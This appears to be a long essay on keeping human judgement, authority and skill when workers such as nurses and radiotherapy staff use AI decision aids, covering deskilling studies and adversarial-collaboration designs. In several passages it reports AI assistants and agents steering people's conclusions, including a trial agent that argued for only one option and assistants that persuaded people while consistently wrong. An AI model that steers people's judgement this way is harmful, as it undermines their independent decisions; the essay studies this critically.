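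An employer can check each part separately. To test knowledge, it can measure how well workers judge cases without the AI, and it should repeat the test occasionally because skills can fade. To test independence, it can ask workers for their view before showing them the AI's, or vary the AI's answer as in the Anthropic trial. A hospital could flip alerts at random on old patient records in a training session and tell the nurses afterwards, but it must not do this with real alerts. To test freedom, it can look at what happened to the last ten people who disagreed, including how long they waited for permission and whether anyone disciplined them.

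Workers who have the final say when a system is introduced may not keep it. Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026) presents a paper by Arthur Sidney, who argues that people must keep the ability to intervene as systems and suppliers change. He calls the gradual loss of authority in practice "authority drift". For example, a hospital might introduce optional alerts, then require nurses to give a written reason for every override, and later cut staff because the alerts seem reliable, all without changing the nurses' job description.

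### What override records can show

Many systems log how often workers override them, and managers may be tempted to use this rate to measure oversight. Detailed records can be useful because they might show that nurses never override alerts on the busiest shifts, that requests for permission take 40 minutes on one ward, or that overrides stopped after a colleague's disciplinary hearing. If the records include the eventual diagnosis, they might also show that nurses are usually right about a certain kind of patient, which would be a good reason to let them decide those cases.

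The rate alone shows very little. Suppose three nurses each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

| How the nurse overrides | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Picks 20 cases at random | 20 | Fewer than 1 on average | About 39 |
| Catches one error in ten | 200 | 20 | 180 |

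Three nurses override their AI at the same rate. The first has excellent judgement and a good AI. The second has the same AI but adds no useful judgement of her own, and her random overrides nearly double the number of errors. The third has a poor AI and mostly defers to it.

A low override rate does not prove deference, because the first nurse judges every case well. The rate also does not capture much of the deference that occurs. An override log would have recorded little of the agent's influence on the analysts, since many had probably formed no opinion of their own that could conflict with its suggestions.

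A low override rate also doesn't prove that the AI is good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant. When participants weren't told the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. The questions were deliberately difficult puzzles, and a nurse knows far more about her patients than these participants knew about physics. But she may go home before the blood test results arrive and never find out whether the alert was right. Her hospital could send her the results,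 both for the alerts she overrode and for those she followed.

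## Can workers keep the skill that their authority depends on?

A nurse can recognise a false alert only if she can still assess a patient herself. If software makes the assessment for years, she may lose this ability, and with it the best argument for letting her decide. Suppose again that an AI is right 90% of the time and a nurse 80%, with independent errors, so that she is right in about 31% of their disagreements. If lack of practice lowers her accuracy to 70%, that share falls to about 21%. If an employer took decisions away from her because the AI was more accurate, her loss of practice would then strengthen the employer's case each year.

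### Bainbridge's ironies

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, worried engineers long before hospitals had AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described how it happens in industrial plants and aircraft. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the rest to the operators, who have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

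Monitoring an automated process does not maintain the skill needed to take it over. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas novices overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only monitoring, experienced operators may have become novices again. But when they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

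The same applies to judgement. People retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the results. Monitoring is a poor substitute, because even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Those working in 1983 had learned to run their plants by hand before automation, but their successors would not have that experience. The more reliable a system is, the less practice its operators get, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

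Today's AI often leaves people more involved than this. A radiologist who reads scans with AI still looks at scans all day, so she might lose less skill than an operator who waits for an alarm, or she might lose it without noticing.

### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI tool for planning radiotherapy at a North American hospital system with five sites. Planners must aim the radiation to destroy the tumour while sparing nearby organs, and several plans may be defensible. The tool, which the researchers call RadPlan, proposes a plan for staff to review and adjust. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists (the doctors in charge), 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 observation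 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

RadPlan was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning was 15% faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff felt more confident. But within months, some staff noticed changes in how they worked. A dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting," because he less often sensed immediately when something was off in a complex plan. Ehsan and colleagues call such effects asymptomatic because they caused no errors that would show up in the hospital's figures.

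By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. The researchers asked a couple of staff to make a plan without AI, and the staff managed it but took longer than they once had. Experience seemed to offer some protection. One senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan when a patient had unusual anatomy, whereas less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much even in complex cases.

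Early on, some staff called RadPlan a teammate, but later they worried about becoming "button-pushers" or "AI babysitters". They were less afraid of losing their jobs than of the work becoming empty, which is the loss that Malone and colleagues describe.

When staff raised concerns, the researchers added a display next to the AI's predictions that showed who had done what on a case, when, and why. Clinicians could see their colleagues' reasons in similar earlier cases, including facts the AI did not have, such as a foreign patient's visa restrictions. Only clinicians could see this log, and they could hide their names. The researchers also kept the data separate from performance measures to limit surveillance.

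Participants said the display helped them judge when not to rely on the AI. Seeing colleagues reject its suggestions made them question their own quick approvals, and they learned from how others handled difficult cases. The log also helped in disputes with management. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed, and the team used its records to prevent a staff cut. Teams can use the log this way and still keep managers out of it only if clinicians choose what to release.

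It is less clear that the display preserved anyone's skill. Staff had been using it since about the middle of the year, yet in the ninth month dosimetrists still reported getting worse at planning by hand. This is not very surprising, since reading a colleague's reasons gives little practice in making a plan. But no comparison group worked without the display, so the decline might have been worse if staff had not had it.

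Ehsan and colleagues then worked with the participants to develop a broader framework with three steps: notice a decline in skill early, contain it, and recover the skill. For example, if a clinician approves a borderline plan with a single click, the system could flag the approval, a colleague could review the plan without AI, and the two could record their reasons. The framework also includes regular planning without AI, a list of tasks not to automate, and a right to override the AI without penalty.

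To evaluate the framework, the researchers held one workshop with seven healthcare staff who were new to the study and another with ten software workers. Both groups applied the framework to scenarios they had devised. In the software scenario, a junior engineer accepted AI-written tax code without review, and the code rounded pennies the wrong way. The group proposed that two people review any unedited AI code without using AI, and that engineers practise coding by hand every month. Participants found the framework practical but worried that the routines would become mere formalities. The workshops showed that people could turn the framework into concrete rules, but nobody followed the rules for long enough to find out whether they preserve skill.

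A qualitative study like this can reveal changes that a hospital does not measure and explain how they might happen. It cannot establish how much skill the staff lost or whether the AI was responsible, because nobody had tested their unaided planning before they began using RadPlan and there was no comparison hospital. People are also unreliable judges of their own skill, and a year of discussing skill loss may have made participants more likely to perceive it. Because the study covered one tool at one hospital system, it also cannot show how common the problem is.

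### Did endoscopists get worse?

Studies of colonoscopy come closer to measuring skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

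*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

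The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. The centres performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI), mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could happen without any loss of skill if those rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so any real decline may have mostly affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

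*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. In a reply to letters in the journal, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

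| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate without AI had changed significantly. The experienced doctors' data are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but are consistent with a smaller one. However, the AI had made little difference to these doctors even when it was on, so they may never have depended on it.

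Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI did not decline even though the centre used AI throughout, which counts against this being the full explanation. But three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss, and this study was not randomised either.

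These studies make deskilling a serious possibility, not an established effect. If the Polish decline was real, it happened within about three months to doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience. That looks more like a change in attention than forgotten knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that supports this reading, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI help. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a marker on the screen might recover quickly, but one who never learned to search without it would need training.

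### Staff who welcomed the AI

The 32 staff in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gave a much happier account. They worked at five English cancer centres that had used AI for at least a year. The AI outlined the healthy organs near a tumour, on as many as a hundred images per scan, so that planners could protect those organs from radiation. Staff then corrected the outlines, and an oncologist approved them. In King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026), a clinical scientist recalls that drawing the outlines by hand took between half an hour and two hours per patient. The AI produced a draft in five or ten minutes.

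Staff were overwhelmingly positive about the AI and said they could spend more time on treatment planning, research and improving the service. The AI made basic mistakes, and correcting them reassured staff that their judgement was still necessary. "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps," one oncologist said. Baeza and colleagues call this a partial discard of the work, in which professionals gave up the routine first draft but kept their authority over the result.

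Like the Indian customer service agents who were free to ignore their software's prompts, these staff felt autonomous even though the AI offered its own answer every time.

The nature of the task probably explains much of the difference from RadPlan. An expert can often see on the scan that an outline has missed the edge of an organ. A treatment plan involves trade-offs with no single correct answer, so experts have more trouble noticing when their judgement is getting worse. Many of the North American staff also regarded planning as central to their craft, while the English staff found outlining tedious. Formal authority does not explain the contrast, because clinicians could change the AI's output in both places.

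The researchers also asked different questions. Ehsan and colleagues asked staff whether their intuition still felt sharp. Baeza and colleagues asked staff about their experience of the tools but did not test whether they could still outline organs by hand. Asked what would happen without the AI, one oncologist replied, "We cannot do without AI". This is high praise for the tools, but someone who had lost the skill of outlining by hand might say the same.

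People can therefore be glad to give up a task and still become worse at it, which matters if they need the same knowledge to check the AI's work. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, 92% of those who used such software found it helpful, but nearly half of all respondents worried that trainees would learn less about how anatomy appears on scans.

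### Keeping in practice

An employer doesn't need to preserve every skill. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not harmful in itself for doctors to practise a task less because AI does it reliably, but that it becomes unsafe if they lose the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. For example, a cancer centre could let its staff get slow at drawing outlines, but they must still notice when an outline cuts through a kidney.

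Workers can keep such judgement in use by deciding before they see the AI's answer. This would also guard against the kind of steering seen in the Anthropic trial. It adds little work when the judgement is quick, since a nurse can note in seconds whether she suspects sepsis. But a dosimetrist who made a complete plan first would lose all the time that RadPlan saved. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

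A physicist in the RadPlan study found an easier way to make people think before they see the AI's output. Each week, colleagues guessed what the AI would propose before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. However, a guess can match the AI's proposal and still be wrong. There is no good evidence that either this game or deciding first preserves skill. Budzyń and colleagues say only that techniques that prompt critical thinking might help, and they call for trials.

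Working regularly without AI is the more direct way to keep the skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on a simulator. Some RadPlan users did something similar on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another outlined organs by hand once a week and recorded it as quality assurance.

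Someone who does one case in 20 by hand loses only about a twentieth of the time the AI saves, or somewhat more if they have become slow. The harm to patients can be more serious. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if a hospital switched the AI off for 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about four fewer patients. With scans, a hospital can avoid this harm by having a radiologist read them first and then running the AI before anyone acts on the result. Practising on simulators also avoids harming patients, but as Bainbridge pointed out, simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

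Practice without AI may also not be enough. After they began using AI, the Polish endoscopists still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, much more than anyone proposes for a drill, but their detection rate fell. If the AI caused that fall, people may need feedback as well as practice. This is a good reason to audit performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues advise.

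Such audits need many cases, however. Even if an endoscopist's true detection rate stayed at 28%, the rates observed in two batches of 100 examinations would differ by six percentage points or more over a third of the time by chance. A hospital should therefore pool results from many doctors before concluding that skills have declined, and should not discipline anyone over a small sample.

Trainees are most at risk because they may never acquire the skill. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors got better results with the AI but did not measurably improve at finding polyps themselves. A hospital that assessed trainees only on their work with AI would overestimate what they could do alone.

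In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers how to acquire and maintain competence. It rests on formal expert consensus, so it is not evidence that any particular method works. Bainbridge's argument suggests that trainees need more than lessons and occasional drills, because people don't understand or remember things well when they learn them without practice. Trainees would need posts in which they examine patients, make real decisions and learn the outcomes, with a senior colleague ready to step in.

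These posts would be expensive because trainees work more slowly and need supervision. Their patients also gain the most from AI, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees and early-career doctors first, which conflicts with the case for making them practise without it. A supervisor could re-examine the bowel and catch some of what they missed, but this would take time.

The hospital pays for this training now, but the benefit comes years later, perhaps at another hospital. The time AI saves could provide some of the hours needed for training, but other demands compete for it. An administrator in the RadPlan study said the board wanted a 20% rise in productivity, and a staff member in England said they were treating more patients than before. A hospital that wants its staff to keep practising will probably have to reserve hours for it in the rota before introducing the AI.

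## How would an AI work that questions the worker's decision instead of making its own?

In adversarial collaboration, the design that Malone and colleagues prefer, the worker decides first and the AI then looks for weaknesses in her reasons. The name comes from a method that scientists use to settle disputes. Malone and colleagues aim to protect workers' authority and epistemic agency, not their skills, but workers would also get some practice during ordinary work because they would have to reach a judgement before the AI could begin.

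### The method in science

Researchers who disagree usually take turns publishing critiques of each other. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained in a 2003 article that these exchanges were bitter and unproductive, according to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025). In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he describes how critics caricature the other side's position and then refute the weakest argument in the caricature. He wanted opponents to jointly design an experiment that both accepted in advance as a fair test.

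In an early example, Kahneman claimed that people kick themselves more over things they did than over things they failed to do. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they did not do. Kahneman replied that such regrets are wistful, not intense. The three then ran an experiment together and found that these regrets were mostly wistful but sometimes intense, so neither side was quite right.

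A more hostile dispute led Kahneman and his opponent to publish a protocol. Under it, opponents choose an arbiter they both trust, who keeps the records. They accept beforehand that the first study will not settle their dispute, and each side may then propose another experiment. The psychologist Cory Clark (2022) adds that both sides must commit to what would prove them wrong and publish the results whatever they are. Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues argue in *Keep your enemies close* that journals should make the method part of peer review.

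The rules are strict because people are good at explaining away results they don't like. When Kahneman and his wife, Anne Treisman, tested their rival theories, each would agree that an experiment was fair, but when the result went against them, they would find a reason within minutes why it fitted their own theory after all.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again. All of them had finished or nearly finished a project, though, and people whose projects collapsed may feel differently. One participant valued having to justify every choice, because this exposed choices that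 another team might consider arbitrary. The data analysts in the Anthropic trial, who mostly adopted their agent's choices, might have benefited from having to justify those choices to an opponent.

### The worker decides and the AI objects

Scientists in an adversarial collaboration have equal standing. Malone and colleagues deliberately make the relationship unequal, because only the worker has an epistemic agency that deserves recognition. She makes the first judgement and the last, and the AI has a different task from hers. The procedure has four steps:

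1. The worker records her judgement and her reasons.
2. The AI presents evidence against her judgement, another explanation of the evidence she relied on, or the best case for the opposite decision.
3. She answers the objection or revises her judgement.
4. After some number of rounds, she makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it.

Malone and colleagues do not say how many rounds there should be. An employer should set a maximum, perhaps two. If the AI could keep objecting until it had no objections left, the worker would in effect need its agreement, which would make her its subordinate by Malone and colleagues' test.

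Their version leaves out the jointly designed test and the arbiter, so it is closer to a devil's advocate, a term they also use. Without them, a nurse who has put her judgement in writing may defend it with Kahneman's extra 15 points. A hospital could restore something like the test by asking her to write down both her reasons and what she would expect to see if she were wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people can reason well by committing to a view first, if they then try to refute it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. An AI critic would help workers look for evidence against their own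 view, a step people tend to skip.

### The same patient under two designs

Suppose a man's pulse climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours, two days after abdominal surgery. The nurse examines him and decides not to start the sepsis protocol. She writes that he winces when he moves, that his strong painkiller is overdue, and that he has no fever.

The AI raises three objections. His breathing has also become faster, which could be a sign of infection. He took paracetamol three hours ago, which may be hiding a fever. And he takes steroids for arthritis, which make infections more likely and harder to spot, so missing an infection would be much worse than doing a few unnecessary blood tests.

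The nurse answers that pain after abdominal surgery also makes people breathe fast, but she had overlooked the paracetamol, so she no longer counts the lack of fever as a reason. She gives the painkiller and writes that she will start the protocol if his pulse is still above 110 in half an hour. In the second round, the AI objects that waiting is risky for someone on steroids. She decides to take the blood tests now and wait to give fluids until she has rechecked his pulse, and the record shows how she reached that decision.

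Under a recommendation design, the nurse's screen would show a high risk of sepsis and a recommendation to start the protocol, perhaps with the patient's pulse and breathing listed as reasons. She could agree with one click. The patient might do just as well, or better if he really had sepsis and the software saved half an hour. But nobody would have asked her what she thought, and her observation that he winces when he moves would probably enter the record only if she disagreed.

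The example also shows a limit of adversarial collaboration. The AI could help only because the nurse was already assessing this patient, but much of a sepsis alarm's value comes from drawing attention to patients nobody is worried about. The hospital could have the software call her to the bedside without giving a reason, but she would soon learn what such a call meant. It could instead require nurses to assess every patient at fixed times, but this would take many hours of their work. A ward may therefore need a sepsis alarm as well as an AI that questions nurses' assessments.

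### Related designs

Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, gives the worker evidence for and against the options she is considering, without necessarily recommending one. He compares two friends who both have excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you reasons for and against it. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

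His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location on the patient's back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

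Evaluative AI is less combative than adversarial collaboration, because the doctor also learns what supports her view and chooses which options to examine. She doesn't have to commit to an answer first. But the tool has already influenced the decision by not highlighting four of the diagnoses, and a doctor in a hurry may never look at them.

Miller distinguishes evaluative AI from cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they rely on a recommendation, for example by asking for their own answer first. The software still recommends an answer, so in Miller's terms this is a delayed version of Bluster.

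An AI can also ask the worker questions, but the effect on her authority depends on how her answers are used. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "reflection machines", prompts that keep people thinking critically when they use decision support. The worker answers for her own benefit and then decides. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, the AI asks a person to resolve ambiguities it finds in a business problem, then generates the decision itself.

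A hospital that already uses software to make recommendations can direct the criticism at that software. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest "defeaters", signals that an output may be unreliable and that the worker should check other evidence. In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model act as devil's advocate against another AI's explanations. It might point out, for example, that two standard methods of explaining a prediction disagree about which factor mattered most. The worker then weighs one system's output against another's criticism, which may reduce blind deference but does not require her to form her own view of the patient first.

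People can also take the critic's role. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), studied software that identified web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers could avoid them. Such pages were so rare that checking a random sample would find few that the software had missed, so the researchers paid people online to look for its mistakes. They paid up to 50 cents for each one, with the highest rewards for pages the software had misclassified with high confidence.

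About 27% of the pages people submitted exposed an error, compared with 9% in a conventional check that deliberately included low-confidence cases. For software that detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors people found, the software had classified a harmful page as harmless with complete confidence. A check that concentrated on low-confidence cases would have missed these pages.

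Malone and colleagues mention this reverse arrangement as an alternative to theirs. It uses people's knowledge well, and a hospital could adapt it by asking nurses to collect cases that the sepsis alert handles badly. But the people in the experiment did not decide how the software treated a page. A nurse in this role might likewise help improve later versions of the alert while still having to obey the current one.

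| Design | Who answers first | What the AI contributes | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The AI | An answer, often with reasons | Accepts or rejects it, if the employer allows |
| Cognitive forcing | Often the worker | An answer, after a delay | Thinks first, then accepts or rejects it |
| Evaluative AI | Nobody has to | Evidence for and against each option | Chooses what to examine, then decides |
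| Adversarial collaboration | The worker | Objections to her reasons | Answers them, then decides |
| Clarifying questions | The AI | Questions, then a decision | Supplies information |
| Reverse arrangement | The AI | The decision | Looks for the AI's mistakes |

### Does the competition for trust end?

Malone and colleagues claim that their design avoids rivalry between worker and AI. A patient no longer has to choose between the doctor's recommendation and the software's, because the two produce a single recommendation together. The employer cannot simply drop the doctor either, since the AI can only respond to a judgement she has already made. They cite the German simulation of breast screening as a partial precedent, but it is a poor one because the AI there made the final decision on most of the scans.

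The difficulty is that an AI able to find a worker's errors can usually make the decision itself. Miller accepts that a machine needs some underlying model of the decision to judge other people's decisions. A simple program, however, could flag that a nurse had cited the absence of fever in a patient who had just taken paracetamol, without assessing whether he had sepsis. But an AI that can make the best case for treating him can almost certainly also recommend whether to treat him. A language model may need only a new instruction to switch between these tasks.

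Even if the AI never states an answer, the worker may be able to infer it. Miller suggests, among other options, a tool that waits for the worker's answer and intervenes only if it disagrees strongly enough. On a yes-or-no question, intervening reveals the tool's answer. Silence is also informative, and a nurse might take it as approval. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a similar problem, errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system has not prompted them. They cite an experiment with 120 final-year medical students in which faulty prescribing software increased such errors by a third.

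Designers could hide the AI's opinion by having it make the best case against every decision, good or bad. But if all its objections sounded equally serious, they would not help the nurse tell when she was wrong. To do that, the AI would have to object more strongly when she was wrong, and its strong objections would then act as a kind of recommendation.

In a hypothetical example, a nurse makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 right. Two critics raise strong objections to some of them.

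| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong objections when she is wrong | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Strong objections when she is right | 80 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Share of strong objections that are justified | 67% | 38% |
| Right answers if she always gives in to them | 880 | 740 |
| Right answers if she gives in only when they are justified | 960 | 900 |

If an employer ordered the worker to reverse her decision whenever critic A objected strongly, she would get 80 more decisions right than without the critic, but the critic would in effect be an adviser. With critic B, the same order would lead to fewer correct decisions. Critic B's objections are still useful, but only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad, so the employer needs the worker's judgement.

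The design therefore protects the worker best when the AI is useful but often mistaken. As critics improve, more of them will resemble A. Her judgement can still help, since she could in theory get 960 decisions right with A instead of 880, but only if she is good at recognising its unjustified objections. Decisions with many options protect her a little more, because if the AI objects to one of seven diagnoses, the doctor still does not know which of the other six it would select.

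End users can also restore the competition between the worker and an AI by consulting an AI themselves. Malone and colleagues' argument assumes that the patient hears only the joint recommendation, but he can describe his symptoms to a chatbot. If it tells him that he needs antibiotics and his doctor disagrees, he must again choose between them, however well the doctor worked with her own AI. Malone and colleagues expect scrutiny to make the joint recommendation more trustworthy, which may persuade patients to follow it. The doctor can also examine him and explain how she dealt with her AI's objections. But Malone and colleagues are hoping that the pair will perform well, and if the chatbot proves more accurate, patients will have good reason to prefer it.

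This design seems to reduce the competition between the worker and the AI, but not end it. An employer most often has to choose between them when both give an official answer, and here only the worker does. The employer or the patient can still ask for a second answer.

### Can a critic steer the worker?

The agent in the Anthropic trial influenced analysts by making the case for only one option. An AI that makes the best case against a worker's decision influences the worker in much the same way, perhaps more strongly. *CritiqueCrew* (2026), a study of AI feedback for designers, describes critique as both finding errors and shaping how people interpret a design and which direction they take. The description also fits other work.

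A critic would argue against whatever answer the worker gave, whereas the agent in the trial promoted an option chosen beforehand by coin flip. If an analyst chose yield relative to costs, the critic would argue for yield per hectare, and vice versa. It should therefore be less likely to move every analyst to the same conclusion.

That holds only if the critic argues about equally forcefully against either decision. A hospital's AI might always warn nurses about missed infections but rarely about the harm of unnecessary fluids. Nurses would then treat more and more patients, even though the AI had never recommended treatment. The hospital could check for this by submitting each old case twice, once with a decision to treat and once with a decision not to, and comparing the objections.

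Even an impartial critic can do harm if it is too persuasive. Suppose again that the nurse is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and that the AI talks her out of one in ten of her decisions, right and wrong alike. She corrects 20 errors but abandons 80 good decisions, which leaves her right in 740 cases. Because she starts out right four times as often as wrong, the AI does more good than harm only if it is more than four times as likely to change her mind when she is wrong as when she is right. We can't assume it will be, given how persuasive the always-wrong assistant was in the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues. Suh and colleagues cite a study in which 306 people decided on loan applications, and a chat assistant's plausible explanations led people to trust an AI even when its predictions were wrong.

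*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) turns this concern into two requirements. The conversation should not spoil a judgement the person would have got right, and it should help her avoid a mistake she was likely to make. Its method lets users set limits on how often the collaboration may fail in each way. A hospital could use the same two measures to test a critic if it found out which decisions had been right.

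### What the employer has to guarantee

Software can ask for the worker's judgement before showing her anything, limit the number of rounds and withhold its own answer. It can also follow Miller's recommendation to record the rejected alternatives and the evidence for and against a decision, including evidence that the worker had and the software did not.

However, users can turn the same system back into an adviser. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analyses 250,000 conversations, finds that the relationship between person and AI depends on how people choose to behave and is not fixed by the task. A tired nurse may ask the critic what it would do. Forbidding this would protect her judgement but limit her authority by taking away another of her choices. Letting her ask after she has recorded her own view seems a better compromise.

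It is different if the employer makes the switch. A manager could turn on recommendations for everyone, or keep the critic and require nurses to satisfy it before they act. Only a commitment from the employer can prevent this. It should say that a nurse may go ahead despite an unanswered objection, and that managers will not change the AI's role without her agreement or her representatives'.

Another danger is that the hospital could use the records to rank the nurses or to argue that the AI should decide. After a year, it would know how often the AI's objections had been right and how often each nurse had rejected them. But the records might also show that nurses were dismissing good objections and harming patients, so the hospital should keep them. It could pool the results across a ward and keep individual records out of performance reviews.

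Written objections can also make it easier to blame the worker. If the patient on steroids turns out to have sepsis, the record will show that the AI warned the nurse and she went ahead anyway. A nurse who expects her manager to blame her for this will give in to weak objections, just as she would follow a weak alert to avoid discipline. The employer therefore has to judge her by whether her reasons were sound given what she knew, not by whether the AI was right. The employer also has to give her time to reply to the objections.

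### Should the patient hear the objections?

Malone and colleagues leave open whether end users should learn about the AI's objections. They expect a decision-maker will sometimes have a duty to disclose the counterevidence or alternative explanations, especially when a patient's health is at serious risk, and less often when little is at stake.

The case for telling the patient about the AI's objection is strongest when it could change what he would choose. If the AI has pointed out that an operation may leave a pianist with less feeling in his fingers, he should hear about it even if the surgeon thinks the risk is worth taking. The objection may also reveal a real disagreement that the joint recommendation hides.

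Telling patients about the whole exchange would be unwise, though. An AI that has to argue against every decision will raise weak objections to good decisions, and a frightened patient may not be able to tell these from serious ones. Doctors who knew that patients would read everything might also write their reasons defensively and be less willing to admit doubts, which would defeat the purpose of the questioning. A reasonable rule would be to tell the patient about any objection that the doctor could not answer or that depends on the patient's values, and to show the rest on request.

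## What happened when such designs were tested?

Researchers have tried to support people's decisions without simply handing them an answer. They have withheld the AI's recommendation, delayed it, had a language model argue against it, and shown people the advice of several AIs at once. Some measured whether people decided correctly, some whether people followed the AI only when it was right, and a few whether people felt that the decision was their own. Several of the experiments below tested parts of the procedure that Malone and colleagues propose, in which a worker gives her reasons, answers an AI's objections and then decides, but none tested the whole procedure.

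### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI needs some way to calculate how strongly each fact counts for or against an option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). It compares how likely a fact would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact | hypothesis true) / P(fact | hypothesis false) ]

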